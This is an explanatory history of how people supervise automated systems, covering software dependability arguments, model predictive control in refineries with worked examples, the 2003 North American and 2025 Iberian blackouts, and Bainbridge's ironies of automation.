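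Littlewood and Strigini's argument concerned what people could demonstrate, since a program could be good enough without anyone being able to prove it before it went into service. They made this distinction again 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The US National Academies also concluded that the testing many certification schemes accept generally cannot provide enough evidence that software is highly dependable.

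A company has less to prove about its software if it adds a separate backup system that doesn't use a computer. If the computer fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup once in 1,000, both will fail together once in 10 million, provided the failures are independent. Their independence also needs evidence, because the two systems may share a power supply, a sensor or a mistaken idea of what could go wrong. When ONR reviewed the UK EPR, it asked the designers to show that the two protection systems were sufficiently different and to justify their reliability figures separately and in combination.

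Engineers still had no settled way to estimate software failure rates for whole-plant risk models. A project for ONR found a lack of guidance on this and warned that poor estimates could make software failures artificially dominate the results.

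## 1975 to the 2000s: optimising controllers take over routine decisions

Oil companies gave computers more of the everyday decisions in their refineries while nuclear regulators debated whether to trust a computer with an emergency shutdown. Their main tool was model predictive control, a method that forecasts how the plant will respond, chooses the best series of adjustments within limits, makes the first one and then recalculates. Operators had chosen set points from experience, but the new controllers calculated them about once a minute. Operators could still switch the controller off or narrow its limits, and they did so often enough to worry the engineers who maintained it.

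### Models from plant tests

Williams's forecast that chemical plants would not have dynamic optimisation before 1972 was about right, if predictive control counts. Shell Oil first used its version in 1973, according to *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003). A French group that included Jacques Richalet independently developed another version and described it in 1976. *Teaching MPC* (2021) traces the idea to theoretical work of 1963 and 1967, but industry put it to use on working plants.

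Rudolf Kalman and others had already developed a method for calculating the best control moves around 1960. Aerospace engineers used it widely, but it had little effect on refineries. The theory generally ignored limits, although a refinery unit is often most profitable when it runs at several of its limits at once. It also needed an accurate model, and refinery units differ so much that deriving a model for each one from physics and chemistry was hard to justify. Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture mattered most, because the people who looked after a plant's controls either had never encountered the theory or thought it impractical.

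The engineers at Shell and in France built their models by changing one input to the plant, such as a steam flow, and recording how each temperature or composition responded. In the steam-heated reactor, an extra tonne of steam an hour might raise the temperature by 0.5 °C after one interval, 0.9 °C after two, 1.22 °C after three and eventually 2.5 °C. These numbers form the model, and the computer forecasts the temperature by adding up the effects of all the recent changes in steam. Such a model is reliable only near the conditions of the test, but engineers can build it without understanding every side reaction.

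### One move at a time

At each interval the controller looks for the series of moves that makes this total as small as possible:

J = (y₁ − r)² + (y₂ − r)² + … + (yₚ − r)² + s × (Δu₁² + Δu₂² + … + Δuₘ²)

Here y₁ to yₚ are the forecast temperatures at the next p intervals, r is the target, and Δu₁ to Δuₘ are the planned changes in steam. Squaring the distances from the target makes one large error count for more than several small ones. The weight s penalises large changes in steam, which would disturb the rest of the plant. The changes must also keep the steam, and if possible the temperature, within set limits.

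The method is easiest to follow with a forecast of only one interval and no penalty on moves. Let y be the reactor's temperature in degrees above 170 °C, and u the extra steam in tonnes an hour. The model is:

y(next) = 0.8y + 0.5u

The target is y = 10, which means 180 °C, and the boiler can supply at most 5 tonnes of extra steam. The reactor starts at y = 5. To reach the target at once, the controller would need u = 12, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.5u = 10. That is over the limit, and the allowed value that brings the forecast closest to 10 is u = 5.

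| Interval | y now | u needed to reach 10 at once | u used | y at the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 12.00 | 5.00 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 9.60 | 5.00 | 7.70 |
| 3 | 7.70 | 7.68 | 5.00 | 8.66 |
| 4 | 8.66 | 6.14 | 5.00 | 9.43 |
| 5 | 9.43 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 10.00 |
| 6 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

The steam stays at its limit for four intervals, drops slightly to bring the temperature exactly to the target, and then settles at 4. With a penalty of s = 0.25, the controller would make only half of the last change, cutting the steam from 4.92 to 4.46, and the temperature would briefly overshoot to 10.23. The engineer who sets s decides how much temperature error to accept in exchange for smaller changes in steam.

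Real controllers plan many moves ahead but carry out only the first, because the next reading may show that the forecast was wrong. Suppose a colder feed starts to lower the temperature by 0.2 °C at every interval. With the steam at 4, the controller forecasts 10 but then reads 9.8. It adds the difference of −0.2 to its next forecast and raises the steam to 4.72, which brings the temperature back to 10. It then lowers the steam to 4.4 and holds it there. All but two of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey corrected their forecasts for stable processes by adding the latest difference between reading and forecast.

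The correction depends on the sensor's accuracy. Most products detected a sensor that failed completely, but not one that drifted within its normal range. If the reactor's sensor read one degree low, the controller would hold the real temperature at 181 °C while the screen showed 180 °C.

A refinery unit has dozens of such quantities, and one valve may affect many of them. In 1983, Shell's engineers presented a version that included the limits directly in the calculation. Later products let engineers rank the limits, so that a controller that could not meet them all dropped the least important first. Monsanto's engineers had ranked the objectives of their Luling computer similarly around 1960, but only for that plant and with equations written for it. Predictive control was a general method that a vendor could sell to any refinery willing to test its plant.

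### Prices and targets

The controller's targets can come from real-time optimisation, which regularly uses prices and a plant model to recalculate the most profitable targets. The program that picked 183 °C for the reactor worked this way. In the typical arrangement that Qin and Badgwell describe, one optimiser calculates settings for the whole plant every day, and another refines them for each unit every hour. Every minute, the predictive controller moves the unit towards these targets, usually by changing the set points of ordinary controllers, which adjust the valves every second. Most predictive controllers also contain a small optimiser of their own, because a disturbance can make the hourly targets unreachable.

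Suppose each extra degree in the reactor makes product worth $12 an hour and takes 0.4 tonnes of steam. If steam costs $20 a tonne, each degree costs $8 and leaves a profit of $4, so the optimiser raises the temperature until it meets a limit. The operator has allowed up to 185 °C, but the boiler's 5 tonnes will heat the reactor only to 182.5 °C, so that becomes the target. If steam rises to $35 a tonne, each degree costs $14, and the optimiser lowers the temperature to the minimum allowed. In a model this simple, the best target always lies on a limit, so whoever sets the limits has a great deal of influence over where the plant runs.

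Most of the money these controllers make comes from running the plant closer to its limits. If the temperature swings by 3 °C either way and must not pass 185 °C, the operator has to aim for 182 °C. A controller that keeps the swings to 1 °C can aim for 184 °C. Richalet's group pointed out in the 1970s that steadier control brought little benefit until someone moved the set point as well. By the group's own figures, its controllers gained $150,000 a year on a refinery column by increasing the flow of a light product, and saved $220,000 a year in energy on two columns at a plastics plant.

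Operators used to do this work by hand. According to ISA, the International Society of Automation, they adjusted the set points of single loops to keep a larger number of quantities within limits, drawing on experience and on advice from supervisors, engineers and production planners. Under predictive control the decisions in the reactor would fall out like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
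| How much steam to use this minute | The controller |
| Which limit to give up if it cannot respect them all | The controller, from a ranking that engineers set |
| The most profitable temperature | The optimiser |
| The prices and the model | Engineers and planners |
| The highest and lowest values allowed | Engineers at first, then operators |
| Which valves and readings the controller may use | Operators |
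| Whether the controller is on | Operators, though it may switch itself off |

The last row matters in an emergency. Two of the leading products switched themselves off at once if they lost a reading that engineers had marked as critical. The ordinary controllers kept holding their set points, but the operator had to start choosing those set points again just after something had failed. Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, warns that predictive control "is not designed for abnormal situations" and that operators still need to know the process.

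New controllers went through a short version of the trial period that Phister had planned in 1959. Engineers tested each controller in simulation, then compared its forecasts with the real plant's behaviour before letting it control anything. The simulations could not cover every combination of limits that the plant might reach.

### How far it spread

In 1999, vendors told Qin and Badgwell that they had installed a total of more than 4,600 predictive controllers, over twice the number in the pair's previous survey, which ran to 1995. Refineries had 67 per cent of those that the vendors classified by industry. The largest controller, at a plant making olefins (raw materials for plastics), controlled 603 quantities by adjusting 283 others, which no shift of operators could have coordinated by hand.

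These are vendors' figures, and each vendor decided what to count as one application. One application could be a controller for an entire chemical plant, or an engine controller that a car maker had copied thousands of times. The total also leaves out systems that companies such as ExxonMobil, DuPont and Eastman Chemical installed themselves. Badgwell had joined one of the vendors, Aspen Technology, by the time the survey appeared. The two authors advise readers to use the numbers only to compare industries. Their one broader conclusion is that use was growing fast.

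Later figures are narrower. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues report in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities in 2015. They write that companies by then expected to use predictive control for many processes, and had moved from asking whether it worked to asking how to keep it working. Engineers also use it for robots, aircraft and energy systems, but Badgwell and Qin find in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* that it is most widely accepted in refining and chemicals.

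### Why operators switch it off

A count of installed controllers does not show how many are running. Many companies track a "service factor", the share of the time that a controller is on, but Forbes and colleagues found no consistent method of monitoring across the industry, so companies' figures are hard to compare. They cite a 2010 Japanese survey in which 33 per cent of users said that dealing with deteriorating performance was a major problem. Most of the evidence on why controllers are switched off comes from the experience of engineers who install and repair them.

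Operators have some good reasons for turning a controller off. The plant may change after the test, for example by running at a different feed rate, so that the model no longer fits. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* lists faulty instruments as a reason for turning off part or all of a controller. Boder, in *Switching off*, adds that engineers may have left out a limit that operators care about. In the reactor, that could be the limit set by the fouled cooler downstream. If the controller doesn't include that limit, it will keep raising the temperature, and the operator is right to stop it. Boder runs a consultancy that installs and maintains such controllers, so he has an interest in saying they need regular attention, but he puts much of the blame on engineers.

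In other cases, the controller makes a correct move that looks like a mistake. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where the steam pressures in two dryer sections control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. With two separate controllers, the first moisture returns to its set point and the second stays off target. A predictive controller lets the first moisture fall below its set point because this brings the second closer to its own. This looks like an overreaction to an operator used to separate loops. The reasons for a move are much harder to see in a controller with a hundred inputs and outputs than in this one, which has two of each.

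An operator who does not understand a move the controller makes may switch it off and leave it off for the rest of the shift. Forbes and colleagues also describe operators who leave everything to the controller and blame it for every problem in the plant. Neither kind of operator is usefully supervising the controller. Their paper has authors from Honeywell, which sells predictive controllers, and Saudi Aramco, which uses them.

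The problem is worse with large controllers because, Boder finds, operators tend to switch off the whole controller when one part goes wrong instead of isolating the fault. Shift work also contributes, since an operator who was on leave during the training may return to find set points moving by themselves. Boder has also met operators who preferred to run the unit by hand, as some drivers dislike cruise control, and he finds that training usually helps to win them over.

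### Limits that stay narrow

Operators can also restrain a controller without switching it off, by tightening its limits. Suppose the boiler has a fault and the operator cuts the reactor's maximum extra steam from 5 tonnes an hour to 3.5. That is sensible while the fault lasts. But if she forgets to restore the limit afterwards, the controller cannot heat the reactor above 178.75 °C. The screen will still show that the controller is on, and the service factor will still be 100 per cent.

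Tight limits were the most common problem Boder saw. At one refinery he investigated an optimiser that ran above several controllers on a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The optimiser had been switched off for quite a while. He found that the operators had gradually tightened the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures until it had almost nothing left to adjust, so they were in effect choosing the set points themselves again.

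A forgotten limit can also cause the controller to make strange adjustments elsewhere. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues use a small example to show how tightening a limit can reverse the best direction for another adjustment, so that the controller might cut the feed or use more steam. An operator who sees only the cut in feed has a new reason to distrust the controller. The researchers note that conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten which limits they changed. One of the researchers works at the Burnaby refinery in Canada, where the controller on the cracking unit has more than 100 variables.

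Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, studied a distillation column in a refinery's cracking unit over 48 hours. Its Honeywell controller had 58 upper and lower limits. The researchers compared the operators' limits with those in the design documents and calculated the cost of each difference. In the hour they describe in detail, seven of the limits they analysed were restricting the column. Four were at their design values, and operators had tightened the other three slightly, one of them from 195 to 191.5.

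An operator had tightened one of the three for 12 hours and then put it back, which is how the system should work. The researchers advised the refinery's engineers to examine the other two more closely. The paper shows that operators can leave a controller on and still take back part of its job by making changes too small for anyone to spot among dozens of settings. It covers only two days on one column, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and it does not convert the losses into money.

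### What helped

Training has the most direct support. Forbes and colleagues report that Saudi Aramco plants made "clearly superior" use of their controllers where operators had attended basic training and talked regularly with the engineers. They do not quantify the difference, and well-run plants may be better at both training and control. Boder recommends keeping a list of every operator on every shift so that nobody misses the training. He also recommends asking operators during the design how they run the unit by hand and which limits they watch. An operator asked at that stage could mention the fouled cooler before the controller runs.

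Models need upkeep as well. An engineer interviewed by the trade magazine Control said that models for sulphur plants last ten years, but others need new tests sooner. Testing used to mean switching the controller off and disturbing the plant, whereas newer software makes small changes while the controller is still running. Saudi Aramco retested a reforming unit this way in about four days, moving seven inputs at once, much faster than the original test. Engineers still check the new models before using them and try to find out what changed in the plant. Dependence on an accurate model remains a weakness of the method, as *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) points out.

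Better displays have had less success so far. In *The MPC elucidator* (2002), Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues studied how operators worked with predictive controllers, found that existing displays relied on tables of numbers, and designed a replacement. Almost twenty years later, people in the industry told Elnawawi and colleagues that companies had not adopted the new design as widely as expected, and that popular products still often used tables. Vargan and colleagues built a less ambitious tool, which gives engineers a ranked list of the limits that are costing the most and marks the ones to restore. The refinery has put it into use.

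A few sites lock some of the limits, so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. Boder sees an advantage in this, because a controller that is off gets the engineers' attention, while one with tight limits can run badly for months. But he also thinks locking the limits may discourage good operators from thinking about them for themselves. If the operator's fouled cooler needs a lower temperature and that limit is locked, she can protect the cooler only by switching off the whole controller.

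## 1965 to 2025: power grids, where people supervise a machine spread over a continent

A refinery operator who distrusts a predictive controller can switch it off and choose the set points herself, but nobody could run a power grid that way. The grid that serves the eastern two-thirds of the United States and Canada works as one machine, with thousands of generators turning in step, and some decisions have to be made within a fraction of a second. After a blackout in the north-east in 1965, the electricity industry set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968 to write common operating rules, which companies followed voluntarily. In 2003 the same region had a much larger blackout, after operators in Ohio supervised a grid for more than an hour without knowing that their alarms had stopped working.

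### Decisions at four speeds

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains why speed matters so much. Storing electricity in large quantities cost too much at the time, so generators had to produce it at the moment customers used it. If they produce too little, they slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. If they produce too much, the frequency rises. Large deviations can damage turbines. Companies divide the work of running the grid roughly like this:

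| Time available | Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Disconnect a faulty line or an endangered generator | Relays |
| Seconds | Adjust generators to correct the frequency | Automatic generation control |
| Minutes | Set the output of each power station | Dispatch program |
| Minutes to years | Set limits, plan for failures, handle emergencies | People |

A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker if they look like a short circuit. This protects the line, much as a protection system protects a nuclear reactor, but it can overload other lines. Power divides among all available paths, and a path with half the impedance (the opposition to alternating current) carries twice as much. Suppose 90 MW flows to a city over two lines, and the second has twice the impedance of the first. The first carries 60 MW and the second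 30 MW. If a relay disconnects the first line, the second must immediately carry all 90 MW. If it can safely carry only 70 MW, it will heat up and sag, and its relay may then disconnect it.

Automatic generation control works more slowly and over a wider area. In 2003 North America had about 140 control areas, each responsible for balancing its own generation and demand and for keeping to its agreed exports and imports. A computer in each area calculates an error from both the exports and the frequency:

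E = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + b × (frequency − 60)

Here b is the number of megawatts the area should contribute for each cycle per second that the frequency is off. Suppose b is 1,000, the area is exporting 30 MW less than agreed, and the frequency is 59.98 instead of 60. The error is −30 − 20 = −50, so the computer signals the area's generators to produce 50 MW more. The frequency term stops an area from withdrawing help that a neighbour needs. If a power station fails in a neighbouring area and this area's exports rise by 20 MW as the frequency drops to 59.98, the error is 20 − 20 = 0, and the computer does not cut the extra exports.

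The dispatch program decides which power stations should supply the demand. The task force described an hourly schedule that operators and automatic controls fine-tuned during the hour; many grid operators now recalculate every five minutes. Suppose demand is 120 MW. Station A offers up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and station B offers power at $50. The program takes all it can from A and the remaining 20 MW from B:

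100 × $20 + 20 × $50 = $3,000 an hour

If the line from station A can carry only 80 MW, B has to supply 40 MW:

80 × $20 + 40 × $50 = $3,600 an hour

The line's limit costs $600 an hour, and each extra megawatt of capacity would save $30. As in a refinery, whoever sets the limits strongly influences the program's choices.

People set many of these limits on a grid to prepare for failures that have not happened. NERC's rules required each control area to be able to lose its most important line or generator at any moment without overloading the rest, which engineers call the "N-1" rule. Suppose station A is connected by two identical lines, each of which can carry 80 MW. When A produces 100 MW, each line carries 50 MW, which is within its limit. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 100 MW. To obey the rule, the operator limits station A to 80 MW even while both lines are working,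 and customers pay the extra $600 an hour for this protection. After a failure, operators had 30 minutes to work out the worst failure that could come next and be ready for it.

### Working out what the grid is doing

To apply the N-1 rule, operators need to know how much power each line is carrying. Instruments send readings to the control room every few seconds, but the readings are incomplete and slightly inconsistent. A program called a state estimator calculates the condition of the whole grid that best fits the readings and the laws of electricity.

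For example, suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. The instruments show 100 MW coming in and 62 MW and 41 MW going out, which makes 103 MW. At least one reading must be wrong, since (ignoring small losses) the same amount has to leave as arrives. If x and y are the two outgoing flows, the program chooses them to make this total as small as possible:

(x − 62)² + (y − 41)² + (x + y − 100)²

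The answer is x = 61 and y = 40, with 101 MW coming in. Each reading is off by 1 MW, a believable error for an instrument. A real estimator does this for thousands of lines, gives more weight to the more accurate instruments, and estimates flows that nobody measures.

The method depends on an up-to-date map of which lines are in service. In the earlier example of two lines to a city, the second line should carry half as much as the first. If the second line fails but the map still shows it in service, the readings will be 90 MW and 0. The program's closest estimate that fits the map is 72 MW and 36 MW, which differs from the readings by 18 MW and 36 MW. The staff can tell from errors that large that something is wrong, but they have to find the cause before they can use the results.

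When the estimate is good, a second program, called contingency analysis, simulates the loss of one line or generator after another and lists the overloads each loss would cause, so that operators know which failures to prepare for.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the area controlled by the electricity company FirstEnergy. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored FirstEnergy's area and 36 others, and was supposed to notice problems that a single company might miss.

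MISO lost its view of the grid first, at about 12:15 p.m., when its state estimator produced a poor result because its map still included an Indiana line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes while he looked for the fault. He corrected the map and had a good result by 1 p.m., but he forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 2:40, but by then a tree had put another line, in Ohio, out of service, and the estimator failed again. A MISO operator mistakenly said that this line was working, so a system engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to get a good result with the line marked as working. MISO did not return to normal automatic operation until 4:04 p.m.

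FirstEnergy's alarm program failed shortly after 2:14. It stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system kept collecting valid readings but had no way to warn the operators that the alarms had stopped. Monsanto's engineers had asked for that kind of self-check at Luling more than 40 years earlier.

At 2:41 the computer running the alarm program failed, and a backup took over automatically. The program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The paired computers at International Paper's Mansfield mill had the same weakness. With both of the grid operator's computers down, the operators' screens, which normally refreshed in one to three seconds, took up to 59 seconds. Some pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

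The computers had paged FirstEnergy's technical staff, who restarted the first machine by 3:08. Their checks showed that everything was running. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the operators did not know of a problem. Nobody mentioned the alarms to the technical staff until 3:42. The staff and operators then discussed a complete restart but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart.

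Meanwhile, three of FirstEnergy's main lines, each running at 345,000 volts, had touched trees and disconnected:

| Time | Line | Load as a share of its emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05:41 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32:03 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41:35 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% |

The lines failed because the trees under them had grown too tall, not because they were overloaded. But each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, as in the example of the two lines to a city.

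The operators had several chances to find out from other people. American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, called at 2:32 to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for this and dismissed the report. At 3:36 MISO called to warn of an overload that would follow if the Hanna–Juniper line failed, not knowing that it had failed four minutes earlier. MISO had received signals from the circuit breakers, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals.

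Staff at American Electric Power saw that the Star–South Canton line was under strain. At 3:35 they asked for a 350 MW reduction in scheduled power sales, although most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW. These requests usually took 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and the line failed in less than ten. According to the task force, the reduction would hardly have helped even if it had come in time, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

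After that, smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron failed one by one. At 4:05:57 the Sammis–Star line disconnected, and the failures began to spread too fast for anyone to control. By 4:10:45, less than five minutes later, the north-east had separated from the rest of the grid. The Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004) calls the blackout the largest in North American history. It affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario and cut off 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

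### Would working alarms have been enough?

The operators had an hour between the first failure of a main line and the start of the rapid collapse. The only effective remedy by then was to cut off customers in the Cleveland and Akron area. The task force simulated what would have happened if operators had cut 500 or 1,000 MW before 3:41. The cuts might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but the simulation indicated that they would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. A cut of 1,000 MW would have been about 8 per cent of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon, and less than 2 per cent of what the blackout cut off.

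With working alarms, the operators would have known that they had lost a line at 3:05, but they might not have acted on it. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, even after a 597 MW generating unit failed at 1:31. It had not trained its operators adequately for emergencies, and it had no effective plan for cutting off customers by hand to stop a fall in voltage. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so a company that used the full 30 minutes the rules allowed would have been too late.

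An operator who cuts off hundreds of thousands of people to prevent a blackout may also find it hard to prove afterwards that the blackout would have happened. The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. It also wanted wider use of automatic protection. Some other regions had equipment that cut off customers when the voltage fell too far, without anybody needing to hear an alarm, but the Cleveland and Akron area had no adequate system of this kind.

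Most of the 46 recommendations concerned the people and organisations that supervise the grid. They covered training, better tools for operators, clearer communication in emergencies, and tree-cutting, for which NERC had no standard. The most important was to make the reliability rules compulsory, with penalties. The US Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first compulsory standards took effect in 2007. A later NERC standard, TOP-010, requires grid companies to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm program fails.

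### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. This time the operators had noticed signs of trouble and acted on them, but their actions helped create the conditions for the collapse. The trade site Digital Substation reports lost demand of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, together about half the 2003 figure. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

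ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the full report, gives the panel's conclusions. The voltage in Spain rose too high, unlike in Ohio, where it had fallen too low. The panel knew of no earlier European blackout of that kind.

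Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to maintain the electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers but does no useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it. To lower the voltage, grid operators can connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

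Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two periods of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08, power swung back and forth about every 1.6 seconds, mostly within Spain and Portugal. From 12:19 to 12:22, it swung more slowly, about every five seconds, between distant parts of the European grid. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to reduce Spain's exports and reconnect lines within Spain, and the oscillations died down. But each line now carried less power, so the lines produced more reactive power and the voltage rose, though it was still within the permitted range.

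The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. By 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Someone had to decide to connect the rest and then do so by hand.

They had almost no time to do so. Just after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under the Spanish rules, most of them absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. A solar farm that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW will absorb only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. The drop in output therefore pushed the voltage up, and equipment began to disconnect to protect itself:

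| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France |

Only 24 seconds passed between the first disconnection and the loss of the lines to France. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants still connected.

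### Automatic equipment that worked and did not help

That day, automatic protection disconnected generators when the voltage was too high. As the frequency fell, both countries' emergency systems automatically cut off customers in stages. According to Power Magazine, these systems performed as designed, but they had been designed for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers corrects a shortage, but it also takes load off the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further, so it could not remove the cause of this collapse.

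The panel found that protection at many plants did not match the requirements, and that some plants disconnected at once when they should have waited for a brief voltage peak to pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its main lines to run occasionally at up to 435,000 volts, compared with 420,000 in Portugal. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age, so some could disconnect at a voltage the rules permitted.

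In the meantime, many people had suspected a lack of inertia: too few heavy spinning generators in Spain to slow a change in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had reached a similar view of inertia in its June 2025 report. It argued that static equipment could not make up for generating units that failed to control the voltage as the rules required.

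Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in this account, but the panel partly supported it. Several large conventional generators had met their reactive power target less than 75 per cent of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short. However, the panel also criticised the manual switching of the reactors, which was Red Eléctrica's responsibility. According to pv magazine, the operators could see the voltage but had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the generators were supplying, so they could not easily see how little protection they had against a sudden voltage rise.

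Some of the causes are still unclear. Small wind and solar plants producing a total of 208 MW reduced their output or disconnected for reasons the panel could not establish, and grid operators could not monitor most rooftop solar panels. Modern Power Systems reported in 2025 that the panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies.

### Taking a decision away from the operators

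After the 2003 blackout, the main aim was to make people better supervisors. The Iberian panel also wanted better monitoring and joint training, but it recommended that shunt reactors connect automatically instead of waiting for a decision from the control room, because people had proved too slow. Previously, a computer could show the operator a rising voltage, and she decided whether to switch in a reactor. Under the recommendation, the equipment would switch it in at a voltage the operator had set.

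The case for this change is strong when the whole event lasts less than two minutes. Automatic reactors have to be set up carefully, since the voltage in Spain first swung low and then rose. A reactor needs a gap between the voltages at which it connects and disconnects, like the one in the table for the Darlington sensor, to avoid constant switching. In the panel's simulations, a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so connecting more reactors earlier might have prevented it.

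The panel also recommended that:

- wind and solar plants respond to the voltage itself wherever possible, instead of absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output;
- Spain keep its main lines between 380,000 and 420,000 volts, as other countries do;
- grid operators check the protection settings at power plants, and investigate unexpected disconnections even on ordinary days;
- emergency systems react to fast changes in voltage as well as to low frequency.

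According to Enlit, the panel also asked grid operators to plan for rapid rises in voltage by keeping enough reactive power in reserve and choosing suitable alarm settings. The panel said the necessary technology already existed. Its recommendations are voluntary, as NERC's rules were before 2005, and it has no power to check whether anyone follows them.

### Learning programs in the control room

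The relays, generator protection and emergency systems that acted in 2003 and 2025 all followed fixed rules. Grid control rooms have used programs that learn from data mainly for advice, such as forecasts of demand and of the output of wind and solar farms. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of a generative AI program to go through reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been searching by hand. Since 2019 RTE, the French grid operator, has run competitions in which programs, many trained by trial and error, operate a simulated grid and decide for themselves which lines to switch.

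None of these programs switches a line on a real grid. But a forecast can affect the grid even if no one approves the forecast, because the dispatch program uses it to set the output of power stations. In the earlier example, if a learning program forecasts a demand of 130 MW and customers use only 120 MW, the dispatch program will order 10 MW too much from station B. The frequency will start to rise, and automatic generation control will reduce the output within seconds or minutes, usually before an operator notices the mistake.

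## From 1983: arguments and experiments on how well people supervise

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that operators of automated plants get little practice in running them, and so may be least prepared when the computer fails. Researchers have been testing parts of this argument ever since. They have mostly used students and simple simulations, though some have used professional nuclear operators in a realistic simulator, and the results from the two kinds of study do not agree.

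### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge started from the tasks that automation leaves to people. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, often with little support. In a process plant, operators usually have to watch the automatic equipment and take over when it fails.

Taking over from the computer needs more skill than ordinary operation, because something is probably wrong with the process and the usual adjustments may not work. But an operator who has only been monitoring will have lost some of her skill with the controls. If she switches the reactor's steam valve to manual and the temperature starts to swing, she cannot easily tell whether the reactor is faulty or she has misjudged the valve setting. She also has to correct her own mistakes, which adds to her work.

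The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace this. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Monitoring looks easier, but research on vigilance since 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm failed. In Ohio twenty years later, operators took almost an hour and a half to report that their alarm had failed. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out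 that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. Suppose deposits slowly build up on the reactor's heating coil. The controller opens the steam valve a little further each day to keep the temperature at 180 °C, so the operator may see nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the reactor starts to cool. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

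Bainbridge's most serious objection was that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for a person. Operators cannot repeat its calculations in time, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because their judgement was not good enough to choose between 180 °C and 183 °C, it is hard to see why that judgement should be good enough to approve the computer's choice.

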